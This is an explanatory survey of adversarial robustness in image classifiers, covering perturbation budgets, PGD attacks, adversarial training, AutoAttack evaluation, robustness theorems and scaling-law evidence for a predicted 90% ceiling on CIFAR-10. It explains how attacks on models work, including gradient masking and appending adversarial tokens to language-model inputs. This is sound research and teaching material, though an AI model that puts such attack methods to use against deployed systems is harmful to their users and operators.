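# Does Adversarial Robustness Scale? Model Size, Human Perception and the Evidence for a Ceiling

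## What robust accuracy, scaling laws and human alignment mean

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone alters its input slightly to fool it. A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "horse" or "truck" for a photograph and "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that such networks misclassify some inputs that people cannot tell apart from ordinary ones. Researchers have since found the same weakness in speech recognisers, game-playing systems and language models.

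Larger models, more training data and more computation have improved most other abilities of neural networks. Researchers disagree about whether robust accuracy improves in the same predictable way or levels off somewhere below 100%. They also disagree about whether networks that resist attack perceive images more as people do.

### One attacked image and its budget

The best-known attacked image is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave it to GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, which labelled it correctly. For each number in the image, they then worked out whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, and moved it in that direction by a fixed amount, equal to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled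 it a gibbon.

The perturbation budget is the most an attacker may change an input. Without a limit, an attacker could replace the photograph with a different one. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, making 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The attacker may raise or lower every number by at most 8, so a red value of 200 may become anything from 192 to 208, and all the numbers may change at once. Each number has up to 17 possible whole values, so the count of permitted images can have about 3,780 digits.

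A change of 8/255 is only about 3% of the brightness range, but it does so much damage because the changes to all the inputs add up. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a simple classifier that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and sums the results. If every input moves by ε in the direction that raises the sum, and the weights have average size m, the sum rises by ε × m × n. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, that equals the effect of changing about 96 inputs with average-sized weights from black to full brightness. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, which is why both people and networks can cope with a grainy photograph.

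Mathematicians call this kind of limit, which caps each number separately, an ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") budget. An ℓ2 budget instead caps the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes. The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, on a scale where full brightness is 1. Spread evenly over an image, this allows a shift of only about 2.3 steps per number, so robustness figures under the two budgets are not comparable.

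Because text has no brightness to adjust, the attacker in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) instead adds a fixed number of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, to the end of a message. Two of the attacks add 10 tokens, and another adds 25.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after the attacker has made the most damaging changes it can find within the budget. Studies of language models more often report the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs classified correctly before the attack that the model gets wrong afterwards. Suppose a model labels 9,000 of 10,000 images correctly, and an attack then makes it mislabel 2,700 of those 9,000. Its robust accuracy is 63% and the attack success rate is 30%. Howe and colleagues leave out inputs that the model got wrong before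 the attack, because those mistakes could reflect either a lack of ability or a lack of robustness.

### Training against an attacker

The main defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs that are attacked afresh as it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it in the form that the field still uses:

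minimise over θ: the average, over images x with labels y, of [ the maximum over permitted changes δ of Loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and the loss rises as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum represents the trainer, who looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss as low as possible. The formula is appealing because a worst-case loss close to zero on every image would guarantee that no change within the budget could fool the network, whatever method the attacker used.

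Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which searches for higher loss in small steps. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. For the green value of 120 in the pixel above, the search begins at a random point inside the budget, say 125. The computer calculates the gradient, which shows whether a small increase in each of the 3,072 numbers would raise or lower the loss. Here, increasing the green value raises the loss. PGD uses only the direction of the slope, not its steepness, so it adds 2 to reach 127. If the slope still points up at the next step, the value goes to 129, and the projection returns it to the limit of 128. Because all the other numbers change too, the computer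 recalculates the gradient at each step, and the green value may later decrease.

PGD could in principle get stuck on a weak attack when a much stronger one existed nearby. Mądry and colleagues checked this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker using only gradients would not find anything much better. The clustering is good evidence for the networks they tried, but it doesn't rule out rare exceptions or other kinds of attack. Their best CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against PGD, a long way from the guarantee. They also found that networks need much more capacity to withstand attacks than to classify ordinary images, which was an early reason to expect model size to affect robustness.

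The defence takes much more compute than ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an ordinary training step takes about as much compute as running the network forward three times. A training step with a ten-step attack takes about as much as 27 forward runs, or nine times the compute.

It also tends to cost accuracy on unaltered images, known as clean accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided a classifier's errors under attack into two parts. Natural error covers the images it gets wrong anyway. Boundary error covers those it gets right but which lie so close to the border between two classes that a permitted change can push them across. Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

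Loss(f(x), y) + β × [ the maximum over permitted x′ of Loss(f(x), f(x′)) ]

In the first term, f(x) is the network's output for the clean image and y is the correct label. The second term compares the network's output for the clean image with its output for the attacked version x′, without using the label. A large difference raises the loss, so training moves the class borders away from the images. The weight β (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ) sets the balance between the two terms. With a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lifted accuracy under a PGD attack from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

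Robust models still lose clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared published robust models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related design and found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and budget.

### Why a robustness score is an upper bound

Strictly, a model is robust on an image only if it gives the right label for every permitted change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that checking this exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which makes it infeasible in practice for large ones. Researchers therefore run known attacks on the model and count the images that it still labels correctly. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed attack may have missed a damaging change. The measured score is thus an upper bound on true robust accuracy,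 and a better attack can lower it. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no permitted change succeeds on particular images, but this bound is often far too pessimistic.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed how loose the upper bound can be by retesting over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Its attacks found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten points. Some of the original tests failed because the network was extremely confident. The gradient of its loss can then be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. When Croce and Hein divided one such network's raw outputs by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, PGD began to work and the apparent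 robustness shrank. Researchers call this problem gradient masking, and it remains a concern. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes robustness tests as particularly sensitive to the attack's settings.

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the network's outputs. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries changes and observes the outputs. Each attack runs only on the images that all the earlier attacks failed on. Croce and Hein offered the set as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest attack possible.

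RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy under AutoAttack. It uses a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of full-size photographs. Its organisers exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, involve randomness or run an optimisation while classifying, because such designs often block standard attacks without making the classifier much more robust. They also publish any lower score that an outside attack achieves. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is still the leaderboard's standard tool. A RobustBench score is the best common measure of robustness for images, but it covers only four attacks and one budget.

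### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss or accuracy from model size, data and compute. The version that matters most here comes from language modelling. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted their losses with

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

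N is the number of parameters and D the number of training examples (for language models, tokens). A/N^α is the loss due to limited model size, and B/D^β is the loss due to limited data. These terms shrink as N and D grow, at rates set by α and β. E is the irreducible loss, which remains even with unlimited model size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the inherent unpredictability of text, since even a perfect model could not always guess the next word.

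As an invented example, let A = 200, B = 300, both exponents equal 0.5, and E = 0.5. A model with one million parameters and one million training examples then has a loss of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.0. Training compute grows roughly with N times D. Using a hundred times more compute only to enlarge the model reduces the loss to 0.82, and with the data fixed, no model size can bring it below 0.8. Using the same compute for a tenfold larger model and tenfold more data reduces the loss to about 0.66. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute, and here it is close to that even division. Returns still diminish with both growing together. Increasing both a hundredfold from the start takes 10,000 times the compute and cuts the loss from 1.0 to 0.55, while another factor of 10,000 cuts it only to 0.505.

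Bartoldson and colleagues applied the formula to robustness by measuring L under attack, using a TRADES loss that mixes clean and attacked performance. They then converted the predicted losses into accuracies.

### Human alignment

In this field, human alignment means agreement between a model and people (or primate brains) in choices, errors or internal responses to images, not whether an AI system shares human values. Accuracy alone does not measure it, because a network and a person who each label 80% of a set of images correctly may fail on entirely different images, or give the same wrong answers on the same ones. People also disagree with one another, so no model can match all of them. Researchers call the highest agreement any model could reach the noise ceiling, which is a limit on measured agreement, not on robustness. Attack budgets also depend on an assumption about human perception.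 A change of 8/255 counts as an attack on the model because people supposedly still see the same object, and experiments can test whether they do.

### Three meanings of "ceiling"

Researchers who write that robustness has a ceiling may mean quite different things, and Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 study contains three of them.

A fitted ceiling is the accuracy at which a fitted curve flattens out, corresponding to E. Bartoldson and colleagues put it near 90% for CIFAR-10. Researchers infer such a limit by extending a curve beyond the data, and no one has observed one directly. Small errors can move the estimate a long way. Suppose three models, each ten times larger than the last, have losses of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.82. A power law through those points levels off at a loss of 0.50. If the third loss were 0.83 instead, the curve would level off at 0.67.

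Fits to real data are similarly fragile. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, re-examined four published sets of training runs, using the same formula. For each set, they found curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit, but whose estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. The 90% figure could still be right, but other curves might have fitted the same runs as well. The formula is also one choice among several. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that more flexible statistical methods described Hoffmann and colleagues' data better, although the recommended split between model size and data was much the same. A fitted ceiling also applies only to the training method used in the runs, so a better method could have a higher ceiling.

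A label ceiling arises when the attack changes the image so much that its label is no longer correct. Bartoldson and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 horse that AutoAttack altered within the 8/255 budget until people no longer called it a horse. The benchmark still accepts only "horse", so a network that agreed with people would be marked wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues call such pictures invalid images and estimate that they make up about a tenth of the attacked test set. Neither more compute nor training that brings networks closer to human judgement solves this problem. The remedy is to remove the invalid images from the test or restrict what the attacker may do. Howe and colleagues guarded against the same problem in text. They designed two of their tasks so that an attack could not change the correct label, and checked a random sample by hand for the others.

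A compute ceiling is reached when the next few points of accuracy would cost too much, even if the curve is still rising and the labels are all right. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated in 2024 that reaching human performance on CIFAR-10 with the methods of the time would take about 10^30 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. Cheaper hardware or a more efficient algorithm would lower the cost but leave the other two limits unchanged.

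The three ceilings are easy to confuse because the fitted and label ceilings in the 2024 study were both near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues take the match as support for their curve. It could also be partly a coincidence, since the fitted ceiling is extrapolated from training runs and the label ceiling comes from people labelling images.

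## What theorems say about size, data and the best possible robustness

A theorem can establish a limit on robust accuracy, which a fitted curve cannot, but the limit holds only for data that meet the theorem's assumptions. Some theorems give a minimum number of parameters or training examples that a robust classifier needs. Others limit the robust accuracy of any classifier, however large.

### Parameters needed for a smooth fit

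Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved the best-known theorem on model size in 2021 and called it the universal law of robustness. It concerns a network's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input. If the constant is small, no small alteration can move the output far. In the form that Peter (2026) gives in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, a network f with p parameters that fits n noisy examples, each made up of d numbers, must satisfy

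Lip(f) ≳ κ × √(nd/p)

Here κ is how far the network's mean squared training error falls below the level that label noise alone would produce, and ≳ means the inequality holds up to constant and logarithmic factors. When κ is not small, keeping the Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about nd parameters. Fitting the points without regard to smoothness takes only about n, so smoothness requires about d times as many parameters.

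Bubeck and Sellke assume that the labels contain random noise, that the weights are not enormous and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. Isoperimetry means that a smooth function takes almost the same value on nearly all random inputs, varying by only about Lip(f)/√d, as it does for Gaussian data. A smooth function chosen without seeing the labels would therefore match the noise in n labels with a probability of only roughly exp(−κ²nd/Lip(f)²). A network with p parameters can represent only about exp(p) noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithms. If p is much smaller than κ²nd/Lip(f)², probably none of them matches the noise, and rearranging that condition gives the law.

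CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 154 million. The minimum Lipschitz constant would be ten times higher for a network with 1.5 million parameters than for one with 154 million. Training on 500 million images from a generative model instead would raise nd to 1.5 trillion.

The law applies only to a network that fits the noise in its labels, so more data does not necessarily make robustness harder. A network that learns the general pattern from 500 million images without fitting the labelling errors has a κ of zero or less, so the law sets no minimum size for it. The value of κ also cannot exceed the variance of the noise. If the labels are +1 and −1, and one in a hundred, chosen at random, is wrong, the variance is about 0.04. The size that the law requires for the original CIFAR-10 images then falls from 154 million parameters to about 240,000.

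Isoperimetry matters just as much, and photographs may not satisfy it. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the assumption and obtains a bound proportional to κ × n^(1/d). At CIFAR-10's dimension, n^(1/d) is 1.004 for 50,000 images and 1.007 for 500 million, so the amount of data hardly changes the bound. Peter replaces isoperimetry with a weaker condition that allows larger deviations from the average. The original rate still holds as long as a complexity term Q, which is larger than p, does not exceed 61n. For CIFAR-10, 61n is about 3 million, far below the 154 million parameters in the calculation above. When Q exceeds 61n, the proven minimum shrinks by a factor of order √(n/Q), and Peter constructs data for which this loss actually occurs when Q is very large.

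*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on the size of the weights for networks with a single hidden layer, though the resulting bound is weaker by one logarithmic factor. It also constructs a smooth network that fits n well-separated points with 2n hidden units. For 50,000 CIFAR-sized images, that means about 307 million weights, so nd is roughly the right size for this design. But having enough parameters does not guarantee a smooth fit. Peter cites Bombari and colleagues (2023), who found that models built on fixed random features stayed fragile at every size, while another type of model met the law once it had about nd parameters.

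Early robust networks on CIFAR-10 were probably not limited by their size. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a network until it classified nearly all of the 50,000 training images correctly even under attack, so it had enough capacity to be robust on those images. On test images, however, its robust accuracy was 47%, about 50 points lower, although its clean accuracy was about 87%.

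### Examples needed for robust learning

Schmidt and colleagues explained this gap with a model simple enough to solve. Two classes form Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, one centred on an unknown point θ and the other on −θ. A typical coordinate of θ is about 1, while the noise in each coordinate is of order d^(1/4), or about 7 at CIFAR-10's dimension. Each coordinate is weak evidence of the class, but thousands together are strong evidence. One labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 1% error. The learner uses the example's coordinates as weights, with their signs reversed if it came from the second class, and classifies a new point by whether the weighted sum of its coordinates is positive.

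If an attacker can move every coordinate by ε, the changes add up in this sum, as they do in Goodfellow and colleagues' simple classifier. Weights copied from one noisy example consist mostly of noise, which increases the attacker's effect on the sum far more than it helps the classifier tell the classes apart. Averaging more examples cancels the noise. Schmidt and colleagues prove that about ε²√d examples are enough for a robust error of 1%, and that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d, no learning algorithm can do appreciably better than a coin toss.

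The proof of the second result builds an attack from the learner's best guess at θ, which after n examples is their average, shrunk slightly toward zero. If every coordinate of that guess is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the guess from each point of the first class and add it to each point of the second. Judging only from the examples, both classes then have the same distribution, centered at zero. The same perturbation defeats every algorithm, so neither a larger network nor a better training method would help.

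For d = 3,072, √d is about 55. If the same ratio applied to photographs, a task that needs 50,000 images for ordinary accuracy would need nearly 3 million for robust accuracy. The theorem does not prove this for photographs, but it gives a reason to try much larger training sets. It also implies no ceiling, because robust error in the theorem's model falls to 1% once there are enough examples. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) notes that the gap in sample size is only a factor of √d.

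The kind of data matters as much as the dimension. In a second model, every coordinate is either +1 or −1, and an attacker with a budget below 1 can't change any coordinate's sign. Rounding each coordinate back to +1 or −1 therefore removes the attack completely, and one training example is again enough. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is close to this case because most of its pixels are nearly black or white. Adding a thresholding layer to do this rounding greatly reduced the number of digits Schmidt and colleagues needed for robust training but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a set of over 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

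### Two extensions from 2026

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robustness on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves one connection. If an attacker can move an input by a distance ρ, the output of a smooth network moves by at most Lip(f) × ρ, so a smooth network that has memorised noisy labels will look robust on its training examples. On new examples, its average squared error cannot fall below the variance of the noise. If the network is smooth enough, it must therefore be less robust on new examples than on its training examples.

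Their further bounds are too loose to be much use for images. They contain the term n^(−1/d), which is 0.996 for CIFAR-10, and halving it would take 2^3072 times as many images. The analysis also uses squared error, whereas classifiers are normally trained with a different loss. The bounds do not depend directly on the number of parameters, so they cannot be used to predict how a larger network would perform on new images.

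Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, prove a benefit of size, but for a different kind of attack. They study in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. The attacker shifts the distribution of tasks. The extra error is at most the sum of two terms, proportional to ρ√(d/m) and ρ²/√N, plus a small remainder. Here ρ is the size of the shift, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and m is the width of each attention head, a component that relates parts of the input to one another. For a fixed tolerable increase in error, the shift the model can provably withstand grows at least as fast as √m, so quadrupling the width doubles it.

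The proof covers one layer of simplified attention solving linear regression problems with Gaussian data. In simulations that deliberately broke some of these assumptions, with m between 4 and 1,024, the tolerable shift grew as m^0.453, close to the predicted m^0.5. Tests on 21 pretrained language models of up to 7 billion parameters gave only qualitative support. Neither the proof nor the tests cover altered pixels or tokens added to a message, so the result is weak evidence about the classifiers in this field.

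### Errors in high-dimensional space

In a high-dimensional space, a region that fills a moderate share of the space is usually close to almost every point. Several theorems use this fact to limit how robust any classifier can be.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, an inner one of radius 1 and an outer one of radius 1.3. One network, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million test points. Yet an attack that moved points along their own sphere, leaving their true class unchanged, found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

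Their theorem shows that any classifier that makes some errors would have the same problem. If it mislabels a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and d is the number of dimensions. An error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and one error in ten million gives about 0.23, so reducing the errors 100,000-fold little more than doubles the distance. The proof shows that the errors are farthest from other points when they form a single cap around one pole. Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even a cap holding 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator.

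The theorem sets no limit on a classifier that makes no errors. Such a classifier exists for this task because a point's distance from the centre determines its class. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, suited to the problem, that found a perfect solution when given unlimited fresh data. When trained on only a million points, the same network made no errors on 20 million random test points but was still vulnerable to attack. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another robust classifier for the spheres, based on the distances between training points. Learning to classify the spheres robustly is therefore difficult but possible.

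Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, came closer to real images. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, an image of d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional cube. They consider any classifier that assigns a given class to at most half of the cube. For an ℓ2 budget of ε, the classifier either mislabels a random image from that class or leaves it open to attack with probability at least

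1 − U × exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

U is the ratio of the class's highest density to the density of images spread evenly over the whole cube. If the class consists of random static, U is 1 and a budget of 1 defeats the classifier on at least 99.97% of images. A distance of 1 is tiny in a cube of CIFAR-10's dimension, whose diagonal is 55. The proof again relies on isoperimetry. The part of the cube with other labels fills at least half the volume, and widening it by a small ε covers almost all of the rest.

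The formula also holds for ℓ∞ budgets, but at 8/255 it gives 1 − 5.0U. U is never below 1, so the result is negative and uninformative. Shafahi and colleagues give a sharper version that accounts for how much of the cube each class occupies. If ten classes divide the cube equally and each spreads evenly over its own part, U is 10, and the sharper version limits robust accuracy at 8/255 to about 87% for every classifier.

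This is a true ceiling below 100%, but it applies to data quite unlike photographs. Almost every point in the cube looks like static, and pictures of horses occupy a minute part of it. U is therefore enormous for these pictures, but even the sharper bound no longer limits robustness once U reaches about 12, if the classifier assigns a tenth of the cube to each class. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems may not constrain very concentrated data. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

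Shafahi and colleagues also argue that having more pixels does not in itself make images easier to attack. If each pixel of an MNIST digit becomes a two-by-two block, the dimension quadruples, but the ℓ2 change needed to defeat every classifier exactly doubles, as does the image's ℓ2 norm. With or without adversarial training, classifiers were far more robust on enlarged digits, which have 3,136 values each, than on CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

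Human vision is another reason to doubt that the errors are inevitable. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* points out that people seem to be robust classifiers with a low, though not zero, error rate. Schmidt and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier theorem by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi. That theorem applies to human vision as well as to networks, so it cannot explain why networks fail on images that people still recognise.

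### The least error any classifier can make

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) takes a more direct approach and calculates the best possible score for a particular set of images. If an attacker can turn two images from different classes into the same picture, no classifier can be right about both, because it must give that picture one label. Suppose a test contains 100 horses and 100 trucks, and at most ten such horse-truck pairs can be formed without using any image twice. Every classifier must then misclassify at least ten of the 200 images under attack, so the best possible robust accuracy is 95%.

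Bhagoji and colleagues prove that for two equally common classes this limit is exact. They express it through optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. Moving a horse onto a truck costs 0 if the two conflict and 1 if they do not. The lowest average cost C then fixes the smallest possible error under attack:

C = 1 − 2 × (smallest possible error)

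In the example, 90 of the 100 horses must move at a cost of 1, so C is 0.9 and the smallest possible error is 5%. The theorem applies to every classifier and needs no assumption about the shape of the data. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) derives related limits and stresses that they come from the geometry of the classes, not from the classifier's errors on unaltered inputs.

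With more than two classes, several images can conflict at once. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) records these conflicts in a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two points, and finds the best possible score by linear programming. Suppose a cat, a dog and a deer can all become the same picture. A classifier that may answer at random can then get at most one of the three right on average. If each pair can become the same picture but all three cannot, it can give each image a 50% chance of being classified correctly, for an average of 1.5 correct answers. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the approach from counting errors to other measures of loss.

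The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy can be proved with the same mathematics, at least for Gaussian classes. Bhagoji and colleagues show that the best attack moves the two class centres towards each other as far as the budget allows, and that the best classifier relies on whatever separation remains. For example, suppose one strong feature has class averages of +2 and −2, and 100 weak features have averages of +0.3 and −0.3, all with independent noise of standard deviation 1. An attacker who may move each feature by 0.3 can shift both averages of every weak feature to zero, so the weak features no longer help to distinguish the classes.

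| Classifier | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best for clean data (uses all 101 features) | 0.02% | 17% |
| Best under attack (uses the strong feature only) | 2.3% | 4.5% |

No classifier can achieve both 0.02% and 4.5% here, because the weak features improve clean accuracy but also give the attacker something to exploit. The trade-off arises because the two Gaussian clouds overlap, so the classifier needs all the available evidence. There need not be a trade-off when the classes are far enough apart.

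### How far apart the CIFAR-10 classes lie

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, directly measured the separation between classes in CIFAR-10. They used ℓ∞ distance, the largest difference in any one pixel value, so the results can be compared with an ℓ∞ budget. The closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart (about 54/255), and the closest test and training images from different classes were 0.220 apart (about 56/255).

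At a budget of 8/255, two images can conflict only if they lie within 16/255 of each other. No two training images from different classes are that close, so the optimal-transport limit on error for this set is zero. The first conflict would appear at a budget of about 27/255. A rule that gives every picture within 8/255 of a training image that image's label would score 100% on these images, with or without an attack. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and is not inherent in such data. Bhagoji and colleagues had also found that robustly trained networks fell further short of the theoretical limit as the budget grew, especially on CIFAR-10.

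The measurement shows that a robust classifier exists for these images, but it doesn't show that anyone can learn one that works on new photographs. A new photograph of a horse may be closer, pixel by pixel, to a training photograph of a truck than to any of a horse. The images are also a small sample, and a much larger collection could contain closer pairs from different classes, or pictures too ambiguous to label with certainty.

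None of these theorems implies a ceiling below 100% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Proving one would require showing that, in the full population of images, some images from different classes lie within 16/255 of each other, and the distances in the available sample suggest that they don't. The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found at 8/255 are consistent with those distances, because an attacked horse can stop looking like a horse to people while remaining far from every photograph of another animal in the sample.

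## Training experiments on small images and the predicted 90% ceiling

No theorem sets a limit for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so the case for a ceiling near 90% rests on training experiments, mainly one set from 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained more than 230 networks, varying network size and the number and quality of training images. They fitted scaling laws to the results and predicted that robust accuracy would climb slowly and then flatten near 90%. Their main formula works well for networks somewhat beyond the range of the fit. The 90% figure is much less certain, because it assumes better generated images than anyone has produced, and a second formula fitted to the same runs gives 87%.

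### The training runs

The eight networks were WideResNets, convolutional networks that can be built with different depths and layer widths. The smallest had 28 layers and 6 million parameters, and the largest had 82 layers and 316 million. CIFAR-10 has far fewer training photographs than the millions that robust learning might need according to Schmidt and colleagues' theorem, so Bartoldson and colleagues made up to 100 million new images with generative models, which turn random noise into pictures step by step. With rare exceptions, a network saw each image only once.

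Researchers usually measure the quality of generated images with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which scores how much the images differ statistically from real ones. Lower is better, and 0 means no measured difference. Stopping a generator after fewer steps gives cruder images, so the team varied the number of steps to make five sets, with FIDs from 35.54 (five steps) to 1.82 (twenty steps). Two other generators supplied sets with FIDs of 1.76 and 1.65. The team trained every network on 5, 10, 30, 70 and 100 million images from four of the seven sets, and on 5, 10 and 30 million from the other three. With one additional run on 300 million images, there were 233 runs in total.

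All the runs used TRADES with β = 5 and a ten-step PGD attack. To score a network, the team attacked the CIFAR-10 test images with 40 steps of PGD and recorded both the TRADES loss and the accuracy. This attack takes much less compute than AutoAttack but is slightly weaker, so accuracy under it tends to be about one point higher. The accuracies predicted from the scaling laws are therefore about a point above the matching RobustBench scores.

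### Counting the compute

Training compute in these experiments is close to

operations = 7,822 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The figure of 7,822 combines the cost of the attack with the cost of running a convolutional network.

Each training step takes as much compute as 27 forward runs. The PGD attack's ten steps account for 20 of these, since each takes a forward run and a backward run of about equal compute. The attack also needs the network's output on the clean image, which takes one more forward run. Calculating the TRADES loss takes another two. The final backward run takes as much compute as four forward runs, because it covers both versions of the image and also computes gradients for the weights.

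Dividing 7,822 by 27 gives about 290 operations per parameter for each forward run. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) measured almost the same ratio in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, with 77.6 billion operations for a WideResNet with 266 million parameters. The ratio is high because a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so the average weight takes part in about 145 multiplications and 145 additions per image. In a language model, each weight normally takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and ordinary training takes about 6 × N × D operations. Per parameter, adversarial training on one of these small images therefore takes about 1,300 times as many operations as ordinary training on one token of text.

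### Three formulas for the same runs

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the runs in three ways, here called the envelope fit, the additive fit and the bottleneck fit.

The envelope fit is done separately for each set of images. It takes the loss curves of all the networks during training and finds the lowest loss that any of them reached with each amount of compute. It then fits power laws to show how that loss, and the network size and number of images that produced it, change with compute. For the images with an FID of 1.76, the best network size grew as compute^0.56 and the best number of images as compute^0.43. For the lowest-quality images the exponents were 0.73 and 0.27, because adding more poor images helps little and the compute is better used on a larger network. The power law for the loss has no constant term, so the envelope fit cannot level off.

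The additive fit takes Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and lets two of its constants depend on image quality:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

B′ = B × (1 + FID)^ζ

E′ = E × (1 + FID)^ε

The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. (This β is an exponent, unrelated to the β in TRADES.) Since ε is positive, cruder images raise the irreducible loss E′. Since ζ is negative, they also shrink B′, the part of the loss that extra data can remove. The team estimated the first five constants from runs on the best images and the other two from runs on three other image sets. The formula then accurately predicted the losses for two sets they had left out of the fit, with FIDs of 14.26 and 1.76. It fitted poorly when they included the crudest set.

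The bottleneck fit copes with all seven sets by allowing poor images to stop helping altogether:

L = A/N^α + [ B/D + (Q × FID)^(κ/β) ]^β + E′

E′ = E + ε × ln(1 + FID)

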